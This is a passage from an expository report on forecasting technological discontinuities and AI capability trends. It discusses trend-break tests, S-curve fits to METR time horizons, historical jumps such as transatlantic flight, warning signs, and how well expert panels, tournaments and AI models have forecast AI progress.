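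The starting point can matter as much as the rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, suggested that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted, but not until the late 2020s on the longer trend. If a week means 40 working hours and the standard is a 50% success rate, then starting from 17 hours, agents would need 1.2 doublings to reach a week. Even at seven months per doubling, they would get there around the start of 2027.

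### Testing for a trend break

The simplest way to test for a trend break is to divide the record at some date, fit a line to each part and compare the slopes. An ordinary significance test works if the forecaster chose the date for a reason unrelated to the slopes, such as the release of a new kind of product. If the forecaster tried every possible date and kept the one with the largest change in slope, the test is unreliable, because random variation will make some date look like a turning point. One solution is to simulate many records in which the rate never changes, search them in the same way and count the false alarms.

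Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for AI. They needed a long record, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. So they combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale, using the equation

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Dates play no part in the equation, so any trend in *C* over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the researchers work, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

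In the simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months if the data were not too noisy. But when the rate had not changed, they got a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate has doubled, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 40%, even if the test never missed a real doubling.

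In the real data, they found the best break point in April 2024. The yearly gain in capability rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. With later data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a similar increase, 90%, from the same month. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward, with a warning that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

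The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Researchers often attribute it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. In METR's horizon data, the estimated acceleration begins in October 2024 and is only 40%. Progress may also have sped up gradually, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a test with a single break point doesn't suit that case.

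Testing a fitted curve on held-out data gives better protection against choosing a break by hindsight. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted held-out data. The capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two separate straight lines predicted these three measures best. The three draw on overlapping sets of AI models, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, the held-out test makes the acceleration much more credible than the break-point search alone would.

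Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. They chose this date because it was especially unfavorable to simple extrapolation. The old trend slightly underestimated capabilities over the next year. The error was small partly because a change in the rate of progress takes time to add up.

Reasoning was a major advance, but the earlier trend in this backtest already included the effects of other advances. A forecaster who extends such a trend and then adds the full effect of every possible breakthrough will count some of them twice. The forecast needs an extra allowance only for breakthroughs that are larger or more frequent than those in the record.

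### Have AI capabilities followed an S-curve?

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as they approach a limit. This makes an S-curve on a graph. The curve's inflection point is where the yearly gain stops growing and starts to shrink. The early part of the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had argued that any inflection point was far in the future, but the fitted curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, already in the past.

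They also proposed a model with separate S-curves for the underlying language model and for reasoning:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the size of each contribution. Because the two abilities multiply, better reasoning helps more when the base model is good. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves with inflection points spread out in time keeps growing very fast until the last curve flattens. In their account, larger models and more data drove progress at first, and reasoning became the main driver when those gains slowed. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, they expect a plateau.

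The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. This does not establish that the horizon will plateau, because Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimizing exactly this error, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models far more weight than the early ones, whose horizons were only seconds long. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested all the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They offer the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have made a rigorous forecast.

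Models released since then have gone well past the single S-curve. A curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so the ceiling should be less than twice GPT-5's horizon. That horizon was 214 minutes in METR's January table, which implies a ceiling of about seven hours. The April figure of 17 hours is more than double that.

The two-part model is harder to reject because its projections stay close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026. That exponential was too low by April, so the two-part model probably was too. METR's measure is little help in testing the model's later projections because its tasks are now too easy for the best models.

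Epoch's index gives better evidence. Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by the inflection point, so on a logarithmic scale the curve starts to bend well before then. If reasoning had reached its inflection in June 2026, the index's rise should have been slowing for some time. But Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to September 2026, when the data end. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is also evidence against a plateau.

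The S-curve account has held up better for models without reasoning. They have improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, compared with about 8 for the best models before April 2024. Progress in base models seems to have slowed, although developers may have put less effort into models without reasoning.

Ge and colleagues could also reply that developers have found another breakthrough since the paper was written. Their theory allows for this, but the predicted plateau is then difficult to test unless they define a breakthrough in advance. Their argument does show that an exponential forecast depends on new methods continuing to arrive before the old ones stop producing gains.

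### Sudden slowdowns

Ho and colleagues mention that AI companies may be unable to keep increasing the computing power used for training as fast as they have. If so, progress could also slow, even if researchers kept having good ideas at the same rate.

Sarma and colleagues make the general point that trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can predict neither breakthroughs nor plateaus. They also note that nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track general intelligence. Developers may train their models to do well on the tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. In either case scores can keep rising after the underlying ability has stopped improving, so a slowdown might not show up in the trend until later. (The RAND review evaluates existing methods and presents no new test of them. Language models wrote most of the draft, which human researchers directed,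 checked and revised.)

A slowdown also moves a date further than an equal speedup does. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the current rate. Doubling the speed of progress brings it 12 months closer, while halving the speed delays it by 24 months. A forecaster who gives each of these a 25% chance, and no change a 50% chance, has a median of 24 months but an average of 27. If progress might stop before reaching the milestone, no average date exists, and the forecaster has to give a separate probability that the milestone never comes.

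## Looking for warning signs before a jump

A base rate gives every year the same chance of a jump. A forecaster could do better if jumps came with some warning. Possible warning signs of famous jumps are easy to find in hindsight, but it is harder to show that anyone could have used them at the time.

### Thresholds on a second measure

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, which the fastest liners did not average until 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have flown the 1,600 miles across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet. Planes became faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record because none could cross the ocean.

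In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their flight added sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed to the transatlantic record at once. It raised the record from about 30 mph to about 120 mph, equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump was so large partly because ships were improving so slowly, by an implied quarter of a mile per hour each year.

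A forecaster in 1910 could have used the trend in aircraft range to estimate the date of the jump, and the trend in aircraft speed to estimate its size. There were later signs too. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for flying across the Atlantic, and several teams entered after the war. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew crossed in stages. Their whole trip took more than ten days, but they covered over half the ocean in a single hop of about 15 hours.

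The missile case is even more predictable, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is *v*/√2, or √(*gR*/2). For 1,600 miles this is nearly 8,000 mph, close to Grace's figure of 7,000 knots. Bombers took about 14 hours to fly from Moscow to New York, averaging a little over 300 mph. So the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic had to be about 25 times as fast as a plane, unless planes improved enormously first. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, traveled at about 11,000 mph and cut the trip to 24 minutes.

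Grace concludes that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump, though she doesn't name anyone who did. She suspects that rockets broke the records for altitude and land speed in a similar way, after improving for years below the existing record. The practical lesson is to plot each rival technology separately, including those that don't yet qualify for the record. A threshold produces a large jump only if the new technology is already far ahead on the main measure when it qualifies, so a plane with enough range in 1903 would not have produced one.

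Four of the ten large jumps on AI Impacts' list were in transatlantic speeds, so this mechanism may be common. But nobody has counted how often a technology crossed such a threshold without a jump following, and forecasters need that count to estimate the probability of a jump from this sign.

### New effects, large budgets and late understanding

In 1911, researchers discovered the first known superconductor, mercury, which loses its electrical resistance below 4.2 K (degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature for superconductivity rose slowly over the next 75 years, and physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986, two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 K. This was not far above the trend, but the material was unusual because most earlier superconductors had been metals or alloys. The next year a related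 ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, passed 90 K, and by 1988 the record was about 125 K.

The 1986 ceramic was a warning sign, since it showed that an unexplored class of materials could do something the accepted theory seemed to forbid. But it came only about a year before the big jump. Grace also wonders whether the order of discovery is misleading. There may be many unremarkable ceramics of this kind, and people remember one only if it came before the remarkable ones.

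A surprising scientific discovery is, by itself, a weak sign that a jump is coming. Nuclear fission and the ceramic superconductors led to large jumps on Grace's list. Using a separate list of major discoveries, she estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 advances of this kind. Penicillin was one of them, and she found no jump that it caused. AI Impacts did not check most of the others, but if none of them led to a large jump, the rate would be two in 70, or about 3%.

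Nuclear weapons combined a new physical effect with a sudden rise in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. By the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. If they had understood earlier, governments might have worked up to it through smaller projects. The warning signs in such a case are a credible calculation that something thousands of times better is physically possible, followed by a large budget. However, the project was secret, so outsiders would have had trouble seeing the budget.

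Sometimes a jump happens because someone finally has a reason to make it. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of around one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. A forecaster can look for other gaps between what is feasible and what has been built by asking engineers how far they could push a quantity, such as a shell's altitude, if cost and usefulness didn't matter.

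The transatlantic telegraph came with more public warning. Between 1857 and 1866, the American businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable, so people knew that a jump in message speed was possible. The date was much harder to predict. After the 1858 cable failed, Field needed years to raise more money, and in 1865 the next cable snapped with more than a thousand miles already laid.

### Which trends jump more often

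A forecaster can also ask whether a trend is of a kind that tends to jump. In AI Impacts' sample, product features had more jumps than other measures, including more large ones (2 per trend compared with 0.3). Measures of the size of objects averaged more than five jumps of any size. All ten trends that had looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any.

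These differences are less useful than they look, because outsiders may notice a jump in ship size more easily than one in a laboratory measurement, and because product features are easier to measure. The result for irregular trends is partly circular, since a jump can itself make a trend irregular.

Jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress, but this mostly helps forecast what happens after a jump. For example, the brightest artificial light jumped in brightness in 1943 and then improved by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, compared with about 0.5% a year before. But a jump doesn't always lead to faster progress. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-meter Pyramid of Djoser to a height of 146.5 meters within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Jumps and changes in rate also aren't independent, since the first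 big step of a steeper trend can count as both.

### A test on electronic components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) is a rare test of warning signs on data that came later. M'Hamdi and Jeong collected 1.74 million product listings from the catalogs of two electronics distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They defined the frontier as the highest such level so far and counted a substantial advance whenever it improved by more than about 26% between observations.

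They first studied 29 hand-picked capabilities and found 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 of which (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In the 73 cases where they could follow the frontier for two more years after an advance, the first step made up an average of 79.3% of the three-year gain on a log scale. In the median capability, only 1.46% of product listings came within 25% of the frontier.

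The figure of 77.8% is weak evidence for sudden progress, because rare, independent advances would produce a similar share of one-year episodes. In a wider panel of 204 capabilities, about 11% of the yearly observations contained an advance. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. The comparison is rough, because the 29 chosen capabilities may have had a higher rate, but if anything it suggests some clustering, as Yin and Wang found for records. The 79.3% figure has a similar weakness, because every three-year window starts with a large advance by definition. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events. Gaps in the data can also make several years of progress look like one step, and an advance of 26% is usually far too small to be a ten-year discontinuity.

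The forecasting test used the panel of 204. A simple model predicted whether a capability would advance in a given year from four facts about its past, including its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, growth in the number of products, and progress in related capabilities. For each year from 2005 to 2023, M'Hamdi and Jeong trained both models only on data from earlier years.

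Each model's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with an advance above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The twenty extra indicators lowered the average AUC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.074, and made the ranking worse in 15 of the 19 years. The worst year, 2009, had only four advances to predict, but the loss was still 0.024 without the two worst years. A different type of model did no better with the extra data.

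The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave chances of 30–40%, averaging 34.6%, advances occurred only 10% of the time, though this rests on just 40 predictions. Even the simple model was little use for setting probabilities. Its mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.0980. Someone who knew the overall frequency and predicted 11% every time would have scored slightly better, at about 0.0975.

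This result shows that a plausible list of indicators can make a forecast worse, but markets may still contain warning signs. The data had no prices or sales volumes, and some of the early models had as few as 55 training examples. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest using language models to extract evidence of demand from dated documents, but they have yet to show that this improves forecasts.

### Mapping prerequisites

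A forecaster can start with a future technology and work backward to the inventions, investments and decisions that would have to come first. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for US defense and intelligence officials, calls this backcasting. The forecaster then draws the connections between these steps, for example in an influence diagram, where each uncertain step has a probability that depends on the steps leading to it. The roadmap for brain emulation is a detailed map of such steps.

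A technology that needs every item on the list arrives when the last one does. Suppose it needs three advances, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2040. The chance of having all three by then is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. In the independent case, a breakthrough that makes one advance certain raises the chance only to 25%. But if the other two already exist, the same breakthrough completes the technology. A technology can therefore arrive suddenly when the map shows only one piece missing. Before 1919, for example, planes were already faster than ships and lacked only range.

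The method works less well for the other historical cases. A careful map of superconductivity in 1985 might have marked anything above 30 K as impossible. Before the discovery of fission, nobody could have put it on a map of better explosives. The National Research Council adds that the number of maps can become unmanageable, and that the answers depend on the quality of the probabilities people supply. It also notes that some of the most disruptive products, including smartphones, combined technologies that people already understood well. Forecasters can miss such products even if every component is on some map.

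### Monitoring signposts

Some steps on a forecaster's map can serve as signposts, which are events or measurements that would show a particular future getting closer. For a shift away from gasoline cars, the National Research Council suggests finding the gasoline price, battery price and battery performance at which buyers would switch. It also proposes tracking the money and researchers going into a technology. The system would issue an alert when a measurement passed a set level, which would be lower for developments with a larger potential impact.

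This rule makes sense if responding to an alert costs little. If preparing costs one unit and would prevent the entire 50-unit loss from an event, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event exceeds 2%. The system could then be useful even though most of its alerts would be false alarms.

For the same reason, an alert should usually move a timeline only a little. Suppose a jump has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A signpost appears before 80% of jumps, but also in 10% of the years when no jump follows. Then the chance of a jump after seeing it is

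(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 7.5%

The signpost has made a jump more than seven times as likely, but there is still a 92.5% chance that nothing happens that year.

The National Research Council argues that people who study a disruption afterward often find that all the information needed to forecast it was available. It attributes the missed forecasts to scattered information, information overload and the assumption that the future will resemble the past, among other causes. Hindsight weakens this argument, because an investigator who knows the outcome knows which facts to collect, and similar facts may have been available before many disruptions that never came. The council's report partly addresses this by recommending that forecasters study technologies that disappointed their creators as well as those that succeeded.

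The committee also did not test its design. The officials who commissioned the report had not asked for a working system, and X2, a separate system they had paid for, had too little data for the National Research Council to analyze. The second volume, the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), lists tracking and feedback among six functions that a first version should have. Both functions are sensible, but neither volume gives a false-alarm rate, so forecasters who want to use signposts have to record their own results to find one.

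### Predicting links between concepts

In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) search scientific papers for early signs of breakthroughs. They start from the idea that many breakthroughs combine concepts that researchers had kept apart. Using papers on quantum computing from 1990 to 2023, they built a network for each year, linking two concepts if enough papers mentioned both. They then trained a model to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later, and how many papers would mention both concepts.

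One of the most useful clues was the Adamic–Adar index. For concepts *u* and *v*, it adds up

1 / ln(number of neighbors of *w*)

over every concept *w* that has links to both. A shared neighbor with few other links counts for more, much as two strangers who share an obscure hobby are more likely to meet than two who both watch television.

The AUC for predicting links was at least 0.95 at every horizon. In a further test on quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, it was between 0.954 and 0.967. These results are much better than those for electronic components, but the task is also much easier. At five years, the strongest predictor was whether the link already existed, so part of the model's success comes from predicting that current topics will continue.

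A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 possible pairs will form a link, and a model finds nine of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The model could have an AUC of 0.95, yet fewer than 1% of the pairs it flags would form a link.

Predictions of how strong a link would become were less accurate, with typical errors of 57% after one year and 82% after five. They got worse most in the faster-growing fields, quantum computing and robotics, where some links strengthened suddenly, which is the kind of change someone looking for a jump wants to predict.

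Maillart and colleagues say they forecast possible precursors of breakthroughs and have not tested whether the predicted links lead to important work. Their two case studies compare the forecasts with what experts expected, so the studies can't show that the model would have outperformed the experts. A better test would be to train such a model on papers from before 1986 and count how many links it ranked above the one between superconductivity and ceramic oxides.

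### A checklist for warning signs

- Write the sign down before the event, with a number and a date. "A plane will have a range of 1,600 miles by 1920" is a usable sign, while "interest in aviation is growing" fits almost any outcome.
- Take the threshold from the task itself. People knew the width of the Atlantic in 1903. If the threshold comes from looking at where past jumps happened, test it on other cases.
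- Name the quantity that should jump, and estimate the size.
- List the times the sign appeared and no jump followed. If nobody has kept such a list, start one and give the sign little weight in the meantime.
- Compare forecasts made with and without the sign on data from later years. Include a constant base rate in the comparison, since it can be surprisingly hard to beat.
- Check how much notice the sign gives. A year's warning, as with the ceramic superconductors, helps someone who revises a forecast every few months but comes too late for a ten-year plan.

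## Asking experts, forecasting panels and AI models

Estimating the probability of a sudden breakthrough from trends and warning signs takes judgment. Forecasters often ask a group of people for estimates because individual errors partly cancel out. When the event is rare, how the estimates are combined can matter as much as who gives them.

### How each method treats a rare jump

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, panelists answer separately and anonymously over repeated rounds. After each round, the organizer shows everyone the median, the spread and the reasons people gave, and the panelists can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panelist to sway the others by reputation. A panelist who has noticed a neglected route to a breakthrough can explain it to the rest, but panelists with unusual views also see how far they are from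 the median, and some will move toward it for that reason alone.

Suppose 17 of 20 panelists put the chance of a jump at 1%, while three specialists put it at 30%. The mean is about 5%, but the median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the specialists had said 90%. Using the median protects a forecast from careless answers, but it also discards the views of a well-informed minority.

An expert survey usually asks each person once, without discussion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Treating a typical expert's range as the range of possible outcomes therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, including the forecasts of those who expect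 a jump.

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers score people on questions that will have clear answers by a set date. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters, the top performers, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it a little. This works well on most questions because most things don't change suddenly, so tournaments may select people who are slow to expect sudden change.

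On open platforms such as Metaculus, people can revise their forecasts at any time, so the combined forecast can respond quickly to a surprise. A platform's software can also restrict which forecasts people can enter. Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, once limited how wide their probability distributions could be. A forecaster who thought a large jump was possible could not assign it much probability without raising the central estimate.

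### Brier scores and rare events

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

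Here are the scores of two forecasters who disagree about a rare event:

| Outcome | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| The event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |

Suppose two forecasters answer ten independent questions of this kind, one always saying 1% and the other 5%, and the true chance is 5% each time. There is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the events happens, and then the 1% forecaster scores better despite giving a probability five times too low. If one event happens, the 5% forecaster scores better, with an average Brier score of 0.0925 compared with 0.0981 (lower is better).

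If each event had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 90% chance that none of the ten happened. If each had a 5% chance, that figure would be 60%. Ten events that all fail to happen therefore favor a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 5% by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 73 such results in a row, and more if the questions concern related technologies that tend to succeed or fail together.

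Few forecasting tournaments have resolved many questions about rare events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. Only 38 of the questions had known outcomes when the organizers assessed the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores are little help in choosing whose estimates to trust.

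### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts from Hypermind on four AI benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests on which the best AI then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams running from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best system reached 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower in resisting deliberately misleading images.

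The MATH result came from a single system, Minerva, whose developers announced it on the day of the deadline. If they had announced it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% by 2025, so Minerva was about three years early.

Hypermind's limit on wide distributions explains little of this miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that even without it, the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and 50.3% was around its 75th percentile for 2026.

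Some forecasters did better the next year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that MATH scores reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of a forecast Steinhardt had made shortly after Minerva appeared. Metaculus did slightly better than he did overall. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would give about 74%.

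The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern over a longer period. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

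Later forecasters knew about these surprises and still underestimated progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later models may score lower on other sets, but the top score counted for 2026 can't be below 33%.

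A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, whereas the previous leaders had each solved one. Together, those leaders had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was wrong by the question's rules, but the result is weak evidence that AI was five years ahead of the panel's schedule.

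In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the 50% METR usually reports. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

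Other forecasters did well over a similar period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were seven points too high on a software benchmark, 13 points too low on computer use, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

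### Missed jumps or a misjudged trend?

Minerva is the clearest case of a missed jump, because most of the year's gain came from one system. The time-horizon forecast looks more like a misjudged trend. To go from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. That is METR's long-run rate. At the two faster rates it estimated in January for newer models, the horizon would reach about 6 or 11 hours by the end of the year. (METR estimated them for the 50% horizon, so they may not carry over exactly.)

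The experts seem to have expected a slowdown after that. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even at seven months per doubling, it would arrive in the autumn of 2027, so a forecaster could have chosen an earlier date without foreseeing any breakthrough.

These groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. That result covers all 38 questions, many about quantities that change slowly,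 so it doesn't mean the rule would have predicted Minerva.

The misses in AI could also be a single mistake repeated across many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this view, which some experts hold. AI abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall speed of progress will get many questions wrong at once. Based on the superforecasters' figures in the table above, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about one in 32,000 if they were independent, but 2.3% if they always happened together.

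This is a reasonable defense of the 2022 forecasts. It works less well for those from 2025 and 2026, because by then the panelists could see that AI had beaten earlier forecasts and adjust. On balance, the record is stronger evidence that forecasters underestimate fast trends than that they underestimate jumps. It contains too few clear jumps to show how well forecasters anticipate them. Someone correcting a panel's AI forecast should therefore start with its assumed rate of progress, then consider whether it leaves enough room for a jump.

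### The CUSP test of scientific forecasting

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether AI models could forecast scientific events themselves. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, popular AI papers, and AI benchmark records. A language model turned summaries of the papers into 17,429 questions, which another model and human reviewers checked.

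Most events produced several kinds of question. The models had to choose which of four technical approaches would solve a problem, say whether a specific result would appear by a given date, predict when the result would appear, or propose their own solution.

The six models were much better at recognizing a promising approach than at the other tasks. On events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from a list 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to devise an approach itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for alignment, which Wu and colleagues interpret as closeness to the method that succeeded. When predicting whether a result would appear, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

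That last result is less damning than it sounds, because a model that can estimate well how fast a field is moving may still be unable to guess the details of an experiment. The test paired each real finding with an altered version that was supposed to be false. One real finding was that a new type of drug strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening certain side effects. In the altered version, the drug did not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 rejected the real finding and accepted the altered one. It also scored about 50% on events from before its training data ended, so its poor score can't be entirely due to not having seen later events.

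Wu and colleagues found that all six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. For a prediction that is *d* months off, the score is

exp(−0.1*d*)

which gives 1 for the right month and 0.30 for an error of a year. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27.

Part of this lateness comes from the way the researchers chose the events. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, and every event in the collection had happened by March 2026, so the right answers all fall within about seven months. If 100 similar projects were going to finish at a steady pace over the next five years, a sensible guess for each would be two and a half years. But only the dozen that finished in the first seven months would enter the collection, and the guess would look far too late for all of them. To measure the bias properly, the researchers would have to include projects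 that took longer or failed.

They have started a separate set of questions about events that had not yet happened. In one example, the record on a test of computer use stood at 79.6% in April 2026, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Asking about future events avoids the selection problem, but only one example has been published.

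Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI-related events, giving both the same background material. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and were also better at choosing the approach and the date. However, they answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any events they recognized, but half-remembered news could still have helped. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the training data for even the newest of the six models ended no later than August 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what AI could forecast by late 2026.

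### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

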